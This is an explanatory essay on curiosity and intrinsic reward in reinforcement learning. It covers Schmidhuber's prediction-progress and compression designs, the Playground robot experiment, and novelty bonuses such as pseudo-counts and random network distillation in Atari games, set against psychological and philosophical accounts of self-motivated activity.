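# Curiosity and intrinsic reward in reinforcement learning: do they make an AI self-motivated?

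## Reward, intrinsic motivation and self-motivated activity

Reinforcement learning trains machines by trial and error. The machine acts, a rule scores the result, and the machine adjusts its behaviour so that later scores are higher. Usually the score measures success at a task, such as points in a video game. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also built systems whose score depends on what the machine learns, for example on how badly it predicted the next image from its camera. These systems, which researchers call curious or intrinsically motivated, explore and practise without anyone setting them a task.

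If engineers reward a machine for learning rather than for completing a task, is it acting on its own motives? The argument for yes is that nobody tells the machine what to do. The argument against is that an engineer still wrote the rule that rewards learning, just as another engineer wrote the rule that rewards points. The question matters because philosophers have counted self-motivated activity among the marks of a person.

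### States, actions and rewards

At each step, a reinforcement learning system, or agent, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. Its surroundings change, and the agent receives the new state and a number called the reward signal. A rule called the reward function produces this number. With experience, the agent improves its policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state.

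The agent's objective is the total of its rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write this discounted return as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1. Because chance may affect what happens, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum.

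A robot starts on square 2 of a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, and can step left or right. Its designer gives it a reward of 1 for reaching square 1 and 2 for reaching square 5, and either event ends the run. Going left takes one step, so the return is 1. Going right takes three steps, with rewards of 0, 0 and 2. If γ is 0.9, the return from going right is 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so right is better. If γ is 0.5, it is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so left is better. The robot starts without any of this information. It tries different moves and strengthens the choices that precede rewards until, with γ at 0.9, its policy is to step right.

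The robot walks right because of the rewards its designer chose and the layout of the corridor, though no line of its program tells it to. The theory barely restricts the choice of rewards. Barto (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that any rule that yields a bounded number will do. The learning procedure runs the same way whatever the number stands for. In an example from *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), an engineer building a dish-washing robot is free to choose the reward function, and might reward the robot for each dish cleaned and racked per unit of time, provided that none breaks.

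Now lengthen the corridor to a thousand squares, with a single payment at the far end. A robot that steps at random will hardly ever get there, and until it does, every action earns zero and it has nothing to learn from. Agents that rely on task rewards alone mostly fail when those rewards are so thinly spread, according to Aubret and colleagues. One remedy is a second payment: 1 point the first time the robot enters a square, half a point the second time, a third of a point the third time, and so on. This is a simple novelty bonus, extra reward for reaching states the agent has rarely or never seen. The usual practice is to add the two payments in a weighted sum,

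r = α·r_int + β·r_ext

where r_int is the intrinsic reward (here the bonus), r_ext the extrinsic one (here the payment at the far end), and α and β are weights that the designer sets. With β at zero, the robot explores the corridor and has no task at all.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic motivation

The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from a dispute in psychology, where two theories of behaviour dominated from the 1940s to the 1960s. B. F. Skinner held that animals and people act for rewards such as food or money. Clark Hull traced all behaviour to bodily drives such as hunger, thirst and pain, and to whatever an animal had learned to associate with relieving them.

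Some animal behavior fitted neither theory well. Hungry rats would sometimes explore an unfamiliar space before eating, and would cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow and colleagues gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle, and over many hours the monkeys learned to unlatch it without error, though they got no food or water for it. A follower of Hull could reply that exploring had become rewarding because it had led to food in the past. Barto reports two findings against that reply. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form the association. Also, a reward learned by association stops being attractive unless the original reward keeps following it, whereas exploration stays attractive without this reinforcement.

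Robert White argued in 1959 that simply adding a curiosity drive or a manipulation drive to Hull's list would stretch the idea of a drive too far. An animal that fails to explore suffers no tissue deficit. Exploring has no moment of satisfaction like the end of a meal, and an animal that seeks novelty increases the supposed drive when it should be reducing it. White proposed instead a general urge towards competence, meaning effective dealings with the environment, which motivates behaviour between one bodily need and the next.

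Daniel Berlyne was more concerned with what makes things interesting. He proposed novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity, and thought that a moderate amount of them is most pleasing because too little is boring and too much is unpleasant. A 1957 experiment by William Dember, Robert Earl and Noel Paradise fits this view. They put rats one at a time into a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. The vertical stripes are busier to a running rat because they flicker past, while the horizontal ones hardly change. Rats that first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, and rats that first preferred the busier one rarely switched. When the experimenters paired horizontal stripes with blank walls, the preference shifted to the horizontal stripes, so the direction of the lines was not the cause.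 On this account, an animal's interest in something depends on what the animal is already used to.

Most researchers now cite the definitions in Ryan and Deci (2000), *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*. People are intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, and extrinsically motivated when they do it for a "separable outcome", such as a grade or a wage. To measure intrinsic motivation, experimenters often have participants work on a task, tell them that this part of the session is over, and leave them alone with the task and other things to do. The longer participants keep working on the task without expecting reward or approval, the stronger the experimenters judge their intrinsic motivation to be.

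The corridor robot with β at zero would do well on a version of this test. It would keep exploring without a reward for reaching the far end, but only because its designer had left the intrinsic reward on. The robot also differs from people in how the two kinds of reward interact. Ryan and Deci cite a meta-analysis in which virtually every kind of expected, tangible reward for performance weakened intrinsic motivation, which they explain by people's coming to feel controlled. In the weighted sum, the extrinsic reward cannot weaken the intrinsic one, because the two terms are simply added. Engineers worry about the opposite effect. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2005), warn that an agent may pursue its intrinsic rewards to the detriment of the task.

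For machines, then, extrinsic reward is given for a specific outcome, and intrinsic reward is given for what an activity does to the agent's own knowledge, skill or control, regardless of how the task turns out. In the corridor, for example, the extrinsic reward on the last square is the same on the hundredth visit as on the first, but the novelty bonus has shrunk to a hundredth of a point because it depends on the robot's own history. This definition does not include enjoyment, and Barto acknowledges that reinforcement learning has no term for a feeling of pleasure. A machine can therefore receive intrinsic reward in the engineers' sense while it remains an open question whether it finds anything interesting in Ryan and Deci's sense.

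### Internal reward is not the same as intrinsic reward

A reward that arises inside an agent can still be extrinsic, meaning that the agent acts for an outcome separate from the activity itself. Oudeyer and Kaplan illustrate this in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* (2008) with a child who does his homework. If he does it to escape punishment by his parents, his motive is external and extrinsic. If he does it because he believes it will get him his dream job, his motive is internal but still extrinsic. His motive is both internal and intrinsic only if he does it because he enjoys mathematics, as he might enjoy a video game. Hunger is internal and extrinsic, because it arises inside the body but makes the animal search for the sake of food.

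Following Berlyne's later work, Oudeyer and Kaplan then define a motive as intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information is about. A robot that seeks surprising sensor readings meets this definition, since surprise is a mismatch between an expected reading and an actual one and could arise on any sensor. A robot that seeks a full battery does not, because its reward function has to single out one reading as the measure of energy. The test is useful to engineers because they can apply it by reading the code, but the code cannot show whose motive the surprise-seeking is, since a programmer can write a rule that rewards surprise in a few lines.

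Barto's account of where reward signals come from further weakens the appeal to location. The standard diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, an agent and an environment, and the reward comes from a "critic" in the environment. Barto and Şimşek concede that this seems to make all reinforcement learning extrinsically motivated. They respond by redrawing the diagram, and Barto's 2012 chapter develops the new version, which divides the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the animal's skin or the robot's casing. The internal environment lies within the skin or casing and contains the critic, along with memories, expectations and bodily conditions such as blood sugar. The textbook agent becomes the component inside the body that learns from reward. The internal environment receives sensations from the world and sends states and reward signals to this learning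 component. The component sends back decisions, which the body carries out as actions.

In this diagram, every reward signal arises inside the organism. A pat on the head is an external event, but the signal that makes it rewarding comes from the recipient's nervous system. Barto and Şimşek write that "all reward is intrinsic", using "intrinsic" to mean "internal", a usage that Oudeyer and Kaplan reject. They instead distinguish reward functions made for one problem (playing backgammon, dispatching lifts) from reward functions that help an agent learn across many problems. By 2012 Barto doubted that there was any sharp line and preferred a continuum, because curiosity also serves survival, though less directly than eating does.

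If food rewards and curiosity rewards both arise within the organism, finding a signal there does not show which kind it is, let alone whether the organism is acting on motives of its own. The diagram also places the critic outside the learning component, so that component cannot fully control its own rewards, though what it learns can affect them. For example, the robot stores a count of its visits, and each visit lowers the reward for the next, but the designer's rule of one point, then a half, then a third does not change.

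An extrinsic motive is not necessarily imposed. Ryan and Deci describe a student who works hard at a dull subject because she values the career it leads to. Her motive is extrinsic, but she endorses it as her own. They also describe people who drive themselves by guilt or the need to protect their self-esteem. This pressure is internal, but people acting under it do not experience their actions as fully their own. Whether a motive is an agent's own is a separate question, and philosophers have more than one account of it.

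### Warren's criterion

The account that bears most directly on machines comes from a 1973 article about abortion, *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, by the philosopher Mary Anne Warren. She argued that the beings with full moral rights are people, and she did not define "people" as members of the human species. She imagined a space traveller who meets unfamiliar creatures and must decide whether they are persons or may be treated as food. Warren proposed five traits for the traveller to look for: consciousness, particularly the capacity to feel pain; reasoning, in the sense of a developed capacity to solve new and fairly complex problems; self-motivated activity; the capacity to communicate on indefinitely many topics; and self-awareness. She defined self-motivated activity as "activity which is relatively independent of either genetic or direct external control".

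She attached different weights to the five traits. Consciousness and reasoning alone "may well be sufficient" for personhood, she wrote, and the two together with self-motivated activity are "quite probably" sufficient. She did not insist that any single trait is necessary, though she thought consciousness and reasoning looked like good candidates, as did self-motivated activity if reasoning counts as an activity. Her argument needed only the claim that a being with none of the five is certainly not a person. Self-motivated activity is one of the three traits in the combination she thought quite probably sufficient, so it would not by itself make a machine a person by that standard. Whether the machine was conscious would be a separate question.

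Warren wrote that citizens of the twenty-first century should be ready to recognise highly advanced, self-aware robots or computers, if anyone built them, "as people in the fullest sense", with corresponding moral rights.

Furlan (2022), in *Mary Anne Warren and the Boundaries of the Moral Community*, argues that Warren's criteria are themselves suspect and that personhood is not as central to moral rights as she assumed. Warren later widened her view, in a 1982 postscript and a 1997 book, so that the capacity to feel could alone secure some moral status. These disputes are about what follows from being or not being a person. Her definition of self-motivated activity can still be used as a description, and its wording is stricter than it first appears.

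Warren's definition of self-motivated activity rules out two kinds of control, direct external control and genetic control. A puppet and a remotely steered drone are under direct external control. Upbringing and schooling also shape people from outside, but less directly, and Warren presumably did not mean to count them. Genetic control comes from inside the organism. An animal carrying out a fixed instinct may have no external controller, but its activity is still not self-motivated to the extent that its genes dictate it. An engineer therefore cannot meet the criterion merely by moving the source of control inside the machine. A reward function that the designer installs before learning begins resembles a genetic endowment at least as much as it resembles a remote control.

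Human curiosity evolved, so the definition would exclude human beings too if it required complete independence from genes. Warren requires only "relatively" independent activity, but she never says how much independence is enough. One remark suggests that she did not require much. She ranks even a fully developed fetus as less like a person than the average fish, and she lists the absence of self-motivated activity among the fetus's shortcomings. If fish have some of it, the trait comes in degrees, and an animal much simpler than a human can have it. Describing what controls a curious machine's activity, and how closely, is therefore more informative than simply saying whether the machine is self-motivated. Four questions help to describe this for any particular system.

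- Who wrote the reward signal? For the corridor robot a designer wrote both payments. In other systems a person writes only part of the rule, and a search procedure or another model supplies the rest.

- What does it measure? A signal may track surprise, improvement, novelty or control over the surroundings, and a machine that maximises one of these can behave quite unlike a machine that maximises another. The name "curiosity" covers several of them.

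- Can the agent change it? An agent may alter how much reward it gets by learning, as the corridor robot does with every visit. It is a much stronger form of independence if the agent can alter the rule, or choose which goals the rule applies to.

- By what standard did the builders judge success? If they kept the novelty bonus because it got the robot to the far end of the corridor sooner, they valued its exploring as a means to the task, even if the robot never received a point for the task itself.

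## Machines rewarded for learning: Schmidhuber's curious learner and the Playground robot

The corridor robot's novelty bonus depends on how often it has visited a square, whether or not it has learned anything there. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then in Munich, designed a machine that was rewarded for its own wrong predictions. A year later he changed the design to reward improvement in its predictions instead. In the mid-2000s, a robot dog used a version of this idea to learn to bite and hit toys on a baby's play mat.

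### A predictor and a controller

Schmidhuber's design has two main parts. The predictor, or world model, takes the machine's current sensor readings and its chosen action and produces a guess at the next readings. The controller chooses the actions. Both parts learn, but the predictor learns to make its errors smaller, while the controller learns to increase a reward that consists of those same errors. One turn of the loop goes like this:

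1. The controller picks an action.
2. The predictor guesses what the sensors will register next.
3. The machine acts, and the sensors register what really happens.
4. The program computes the prediction error, the gap between the guess and the reading, and gives it to the controller as reward.
5. The predictor adjusts itself to do better in similar situations, and the controller adjusts itself to repeat actions that led to large errors.

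The controller therefore steers the machine towards whatever the predictor handles badly, which gives the predictor practice at it. As the predictor improves, its errors shrink and so does the reward. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) describes the controller as getting "bored", which here means only that an action has stopped earning reward. The controller then turns to parts of the environment that are still unpredictable.

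The scheme depends on practice reducing error. In the same 1991 paper, Schmidhuber pointed out that practice often fails to do this in a partly random environment, and that the controller will then settle on whatever is inherently unpredictable.

### Why reward for error leads to noise

Suppose a machine can watch one of three lamps. The steady lamp is always on. The random lamp is turned on or off by an electronic coin toss. The patterned lamp follows a repeating sequence that takes practice to learn. Before each step, the machine's predictor guesses whether the lamp will be on or off, and its error is the share of guesses it gets wrong.

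The predictor is always right about the steady lamp, so its error there is 0. On the random lamp it is wrong half the time however long it watches, so the error stays at 0.5. On the patterned lamp the error starts at 0.5, but each session of watching lowers it by 0.1, so it reaches 0 after five sessions. The table gives the reward for a session under two rules. One rewards the error at the start of the session, and the other rewards the fall in error during the session.

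| Lamp | Reward for error, 1st session | Reward for error, 6th session | Reward for fall, 1st session | Reward for fall, 6th session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Patterned | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for error may well start with the patterned lamp, since both lamps give the same reward at first. After one session, the patterned lamp gives only 0.4, while the random lamp still gives 0.5. The agent then moves to the random lamp and stays there. Over ten sessions, it collects 5 points and learns almost nothing.

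When the agent is rewarded for reducing its error, the random lamp gives no reward from the start, because the error is the same before and after each session. The patterned lamp gives 0.1 a session for five sessions, for a total of 0.5, which is the error the agent began with. In general, the total reward is the starting error minus the final error, so the agent cannot get more reward from a lamp than there is to learn about it. The rate at which error falls is called learning progress.

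A machine that seeks prediction error can get stuck on events that follow fixed laws but are too hard for it to predict, as well as on random ones. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, imagine a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it. The robot keeps crashing into the wall because its prediction error stays high.

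To reward progress, Schmidhuber added a module that learns how large an error to expect from the predictor in each situation. The agent's reward at each step is the module's estimate before its latest adjustment minus its estimate afterwards, plus any reward for an outside task. He tested the system in a simulated world of 100 states, whose reactions to the agent were partly random and partly regular. The predictor's error on the regular reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the agent explored at random. The agent had found the states where the predictor could improve and concentrated on them. But Schmidhuber compared the system only with random exploration, so the test does not show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress instead of error.

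Oudeyer and colleagues made that comparison with a simulated two-wheeled robot that could emit sounds. Sounds in one range of pitch made a toy move about randomly. Sounds in a second range made the toy jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. Sounds in a third made the toy stand still, so its distance from the robot depended in a complicated way on how the robot drove its wheels. When rewarded for learning progress, the robot first concentrated on making the toy jump, then switched to making it stand still, and consistently avoided the random range. It learned to predict the complicated case about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random. A version that sought the largest prediction errors spent its time on situations where it had nothing useful to learn.

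### Curiosity as compression

Over the next two decades Schmidhuber broadened the idea from prediction to data compression. A machine that can predict its observations can also store them in less space, because it has to record only the exceptions. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, accordingly measures progress in saved bits:

reward = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

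where h is the machine's whole history of actions and observations, and L is the number of bits needed to store that history with the old or the new version of the model. L includes the length of the model itself. Without that condition, a machine could score well by memorising everything it had seen.

A thousand flashes of the random lamp take 1,000 bits to store, and no improvement in the model will shorten the record. The steady lamp's record is already about as short as it can be. The patterned lamp's record also takes 1,000 bits at first, but if the machine finds the pattern and uses it to shorten the record to 60 bits, it earns the 940 bits saved as reward. On this account, total darkness and white noise are therefore equally boring, although the noise is surprising in the usual sense.

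The formula compares both models on the same data, so a machine gets no reward merely for turning from a lamp that is hard to predict to one that is easy. The comparison takes more computation as the history grows, and the systems Schmidhuber built examined only part of it.

This kind of reward can also lead an agent to places it has never been. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, every red box in a room contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains noise. The agent soon learns to choose a red box it has not yet opened.

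In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber argues that the same principle explains science, art, music and jokes. Newton's law of gravity is a short rule that compresses a vast number of observations of falling objects, and Einstein's theory compresses the deviations from Newton's predictions. In music, he says, the best song to choose next is unfamiliar but has a regularity that the listener can quickly pick up. A song the listener has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a wholly strange rhythm and tonality sounds like noise. He calls something beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is still getting shorter.

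Schmidhuber's account of science is the most convincing part of his theory, since a good scientific theory replaces many observations with a short rule. His account of art is harder to test because it depends on how the listener's own mind compresses a song, and nobody can measure how many bits a song takes up in someone's head. If a listener loves a song after a hundred hearings, a defender of the theory can say that she is still finding new regularities in it, or that her pleasure has another source. Schmidhuber allows for other sources, such as a song's association with a first kiss, and treats them as outside the theory.

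Barto doubts that any single principle accounts for all intrinsic motivation. He thinks the best reward function depends on the tasks an agent will face, so different agents may need different ones. He also disagrees with Schmidhuber about what curiosity is for. Following White's idea of competence, he thinks that control must have mattered more than prediction in the evolution of the mind, and that prediction is useful only because it helps with control. People cannot change the weather, but they use forecasts to decide whether to cancel a picnic or carry an umbrella. Barto expects Schmidhuber to reply that creatures learn to control things in order to improve their predictions.

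The two views would lead to different machines. A robot on a beach, for example, could learn to predict the tide but not influence it. If it were rewarded for learning progress, it would watch the tide until it could predict it, whereas a robot rewarded for control would leave to find something it could move. People do both, which gives some support to Barto's doubt about a single principle.

### The Playground experiment

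Oudeyer and colleagues wanted to know whether a reward for learning progress could lead a physical robot through a series of increasingly complex activities, as happens in infancy, without anyone planning the sequence. They put an AIBO, a robot dog made by Sony, on a baby's play mat with toys around it. The robot could bite one toy and hit another to make it swing.

The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, or crouch and bite. It could combine these movements but could not walk. Five numbers specified an action: two for the direction of the head, two for the strength and angle of the bash, and one for the depth of the crouch. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. The robot had to learn to predict these readings from its current readings and its chosen action. At the start,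 it had no information about which movements affected which sensors.

A robot with several activities open to it faces a difficulty that the lamps also illustrate. If it simply compares its latest errors with its earlier ones, then turning from the random lamp to the steady lamp looks like a fall from 0.5 to 0, although it has learned nothing. The robot needs to compare like with like, and Oudeyer and colleagues did not want to tell it in advance which experiences were alike. Their program worked this out from the robot's own history:

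- All experiences begin in one region. When a region holds more than a fixed number of them, the program splits it in two by cutting along one of the sensor or action values, for example between shallow and deep crouches. It chooses the cut that makes the results within each half as similar as possible.

- Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. Learning progress in a region is the average error as it stood about 15 experiences ago minus the average error now, with each average taken over roughly 25 errors to smooth out chance. If the average has gone from 0.40 to 0.28, progress is 0.12.

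- To choose an action, the program generates a sample of possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and takes the one whose region has shown the most progress. About a third of the time it acts at random instead, which keeps some information coming in from neglected regions.

In the run the paper describes in detail, the robot at first did everything equally often and hardly ever hit or bit a toy. It then stopped biting and bashing and spent a period just moving its head. Next it spent a period biting in all directions, whether or not there was a toy to bite, and then a period bashing in the same way. It then went back to looking, now around one of the toys, which kept moving in and out of view. Later it concentrated on biting the toy that could be bitten, and often succeeded. Finally it did the same with the toy it could hit.

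One run on the real robot took several hours, so the team recorded several thousand of its actions, built a simulation from them and ran the simulation 200 times. The simulated robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and one of regular successful bashing in 78% of runs. In 34%, it followed the full sequence, looking first and then progressing from aimless to accurate in both biting and bashing. Most runs showed that progression for both movements, but some reversed the order of biting and bashing, and in at least one the robot bashed accurately before it had concentrated on anything else.

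The reward function has no term for toys, biting or bashing, so the robot's eventual skill at them is a real result. But the experimenters had decided a great deal beforehand. They chose the movements, and the usual order of the activities follows the number of values each movement involves: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. They stuck tags on the toys to make them easy to detect. They also gave the robot a mouth sensor that responds when a bite succeeds and a sensor for swinging objects, so it could improve its predictions mainly in situations where a bite or a blow might connect. They let everything come to rest before the next action, which made the results of each action much easier to learn. A robot with the same reward function but different sensors would have explored different things.

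The reward function and the surroundings still did not fully determine how each robot developed. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes (2016), in *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning*, report that robots with the same program and the same initial settings can develop in qualitatively different ways, because of small physical differences and chance in the choice of actions. They also describe a version of the experiment with a second, "adult" robot, programmed to imitate any sounds the learner made while looking at it. The learner began to take part in simple vocal exchanges, again without a reward for doing so.

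### Learning progress in recent machines and in people

Machines that learn from images need to measure progress without sorting every experience into regions. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) train one network to predict the next image and another to estimate the error that the previous version of the predictor would have made. The reward is that estimate minus the current predictor's actual error. When the machine watches a screen of static, the estimated and actual errors are about equal, so the reward averages close to zero. The design is similar to Schmidhuber's from 1991, which also had a separate module for expected error.

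Hou and colleagues compared their method with six others, including ones that reward prediction error or novelty. They tested the methods on handwritten digits, a three-dimensional maze and Atari games, with added noise. Their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games. They also prove that the reward is zero exactly when the predictor has learned nothing from its observations, though the proof assumes simple, well-behaved noise.

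Even if noise doesn't distract the agent, its reward runs out when it has nothing left to learn. Once it can predict the patterned lamp, all three lamps are worth zero, and it has no reason to do one thing over another. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews rewards for curiosity, learning progress and control, and describes conditions in which they fail to keep an agent exploring or to produce more complex behaviour. Belikov suggests combining several such rewards and placing agents in surroundings where energy is limited, so that they cannot settle into one stable habit.

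Researchers have also asked whether people track their own learning progress. According to *The Curious U*, an article comparing theories of curiosity, engineers first used learning progress as a practical device for artificial agents, and researchers later showed that it is optimal under certain assumptions and proposed that the brain computes it too. The proposal would explain why an infant finds it more interesting to learn how its own hand moves than to watch a wall or guess the colour of the next passing car. Infants do prefer to look at things that are new, surprising or moderately complex. But *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* points out that a child who looked only for surprise could get stuck on something like the pattern of raindrops.

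The more direct evidence concerns adults' sense of their own learning. Hou and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ten and others as showing that people monitor their progress while they explore. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes Liquin and Lombrozo's finding that people's curiosity depends partly on whether they expect to learn something by exploring further. This supports a link between curiosity and learning, but expecting to learn is not the same as tracking how fast one's errors are falling. Theorists have not agreed on how the brain would calculate such a rate, and *The Curious U* lists several mechanisms that would all count as learning progress. People probably respond to something like learning progress, but it is unknown whether they calculate it the way the Playground robot does, or in any similar way.

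### Who set the robot's curiosity, and what could the robot change?

Human programmers wrote the whole reward function in each of these systems. Schmidhuber recommends this. He argues that curiosity is so generally useful that engineers should "prewire" it, because a machine would need an enormous amount of computation to discover its value. But the Playground robot's reward function, like a genetic endowment, left much of the robot's behavior open. It did not specify that the AIBO should bite a toy, and it let one robot learn to bash before another did.

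The signal measures a change in the machine's own predictions. In the 1990 design, it was the size of the prediction errors. In the 1991 design and the Playground robot, it was how fast those errors were falling. In the later theory, it is the number of bits saved.

The Playground robot constantly changed its own rewards, because whatever it mastered stopped earning any. Its experiences also partly affected how the program applied the rule, since they determined where one region ended and the next began, and therefore which errors the program compared. But the robot could not change the rule itself. As long as its predictions about biting were improving faster than its other predictions, it would mostly bite.

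## Game-playing agents rewarded for novelty

The Playground robot had only three yes-or-no sensors, whereas an agent that plays a video game from the screen takes in thousands of pixels at every step and rarely receives exactly the same picture twice. In the mid-2010s researchers began adapting curiosity rewards to such agents, because those trained on the score alone had failed at a small group of games.

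### Why Montezuma's Revenge was hard

Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, to choose an agent's actions based on what it senses. In 2015 one such system, DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN), reached human level in many Atari 2600 games. DQN estimates how much score each possible move will lead to. It usually makes the move with the highest estimate and occasionally makes a random one, which is its main way of finding anything new.

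In most Atari games, random moves soon score a point, and the agent can build on that. Points are much harder to reach in Montezuma's Revenge (1984), whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To earn the first points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, climb down another ladder, jump to avoid an enemy, climb a third ladder and pick up a key. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps, according to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018). *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that DQN still scored 0 after 200 million frames of play.

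### Counting visits when no picture repeats

The corridor robot's novelty bonus depended on a count of its visits to each square. In a video game such a count is nearly always zero, because an enemy has moved or a clock has changed since the last similar picture. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced it with an estimate, the pseudo-count. They used a model that assigns a probability to every picture, according to how well it matches the pictures seen so far. The calculation goes like this:

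1. The model gives the new picture a probability, ρ.
2. The model learns from the picture once, and gives the same picture a new probability, ρ′.
3. The program works out how many earlier sightings would make the probability rise by that amount.

If the agent had seen the picture N times among n pictures, ρ would be N/n, and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). Solving the two equations for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

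Suppose one more sighting of a picture raises the model's probability for it from 0.25 to 0.40. The pseudo-count is then 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.15 = 1, so the picture is nearly new. If the probability rises only to 0.26, the pseudo-count is 18.5, because the sighting hardly changed the model. A picture the agent has never seen can still have a high pseudo-count if it closely resembles familiar ones.

The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the picture's pseudo-count. It was 0.5 for a completely new picture, about 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 100.

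Bellemare and colleagues checked the estimate in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side began near zero and grew with the number of crossings, even though the cars were in different places each time. They also proved that, for suitable models, the information the model gains from a picture, a common measure of learning progress, is at most 1/√N, where N is the pseudo-count. The bonus is essentially 1/√N multiplied by a small weight, so counting visits and rewarding learning are more closely related than they look.

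In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to pass consistently through 15 rooms. One run reached 6,600 points.

### Predicting only what matters to the agent

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, went back to rewarding prediction error, as Schmidhuber had in 1990, but changed what the agent has to predict. An agent that must predict every pixel will stay interested in leaves moving in a breeze, since nobody can say where each leaf will be next. Their agent predicts features instead, a list of 288 numbers that a network extracts from the picture. Two models work together:

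- The inverse model receives the features from before and after a move and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the features to make this guess easier. The leaves move in the same way whatever the agent does, so recording them would not help.
- The forward model receives the current features and the chosen action, and predicts the next features. Its error is the reward.

In symbols,

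reward = (η/2) · ‖φ̂ − φ‖²

where φ is the list of features that the network extracts from the next picture, φ̂ is the forward model's prediction of that list, and η sets the scale. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences. If two features should have been 2 and 3 and the model predicted 2 and 1, the sum is 4, and with η at 1 the reward is 2.

The team tested the design in a nine-room maze built from the game Doom, with a single reward for finding a vest. With white noise filling 40% of the image, an agent rewarded for its errors in predicting features still learned to find the vest every time, while one rewarded for its errors in predicting pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. In runs without noise that started farther from the vest, the feature-predicting agent succeeded 66% of the time, while the pixel-predicting agent and an agent without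 curiosity never succeeded.

Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. It crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because an agent that dies early sees only the opening of the level, which soon becomes predictable. It got no further than a pit that takes an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. The agent kept falling in, so it never received any novelty reward from the other side.

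### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, removed the future from the prediction altogether. Their method passes each picture to two networks. The target network has random values that never change, and it turns the picture into a list of numbers with no particular meaning. The predictor network learns to produce the same list. The reward is the gap between them:

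reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

where x is the picture, f(x) the target's output and f̂(x) the predictor's. The predictor does well on pictures like those it has trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones, so its error measures novelty. The team checked this with images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

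If an agent keeps tossing a coin, a forward model can never predict the result, so its errors keep producing reward. The target network, however, always gives one fixed output for a picture of heads and another for a picture of tails. The predictor soon learns both, and the reward fades even though the toss is still unpredictable.

In tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the game repeated the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time, so that agents could not memorise a sequence of moves. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next picture's features went back and forth between two rooms. It could never tell whether its next step would take it across the boundary, so its error stayed high. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for random network distillation and 4,753 for the average human player. In a longer experiment, one run of random network distillation visited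 all 24 rooms and completed the first level.

The method also led to some odd behaviour. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

The bonus did not teach the agent to plan ahead either. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the last room lies behind two of the doors. To reach it, the player has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, even though opening them would earn points at once. The agent did this rarely and by accident.

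### Playing without a score

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Each agent's reward was its error in predicting features of the next picture. The team withheld the score. They also withheld the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well in some games just by learning to delay the end.

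The scores rose anyway in most games. Agents using features learned with Pathak and colleagues' method scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. Random play is a low standard, but some agents far exceeded it. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 simultaneous copies of the game discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses.

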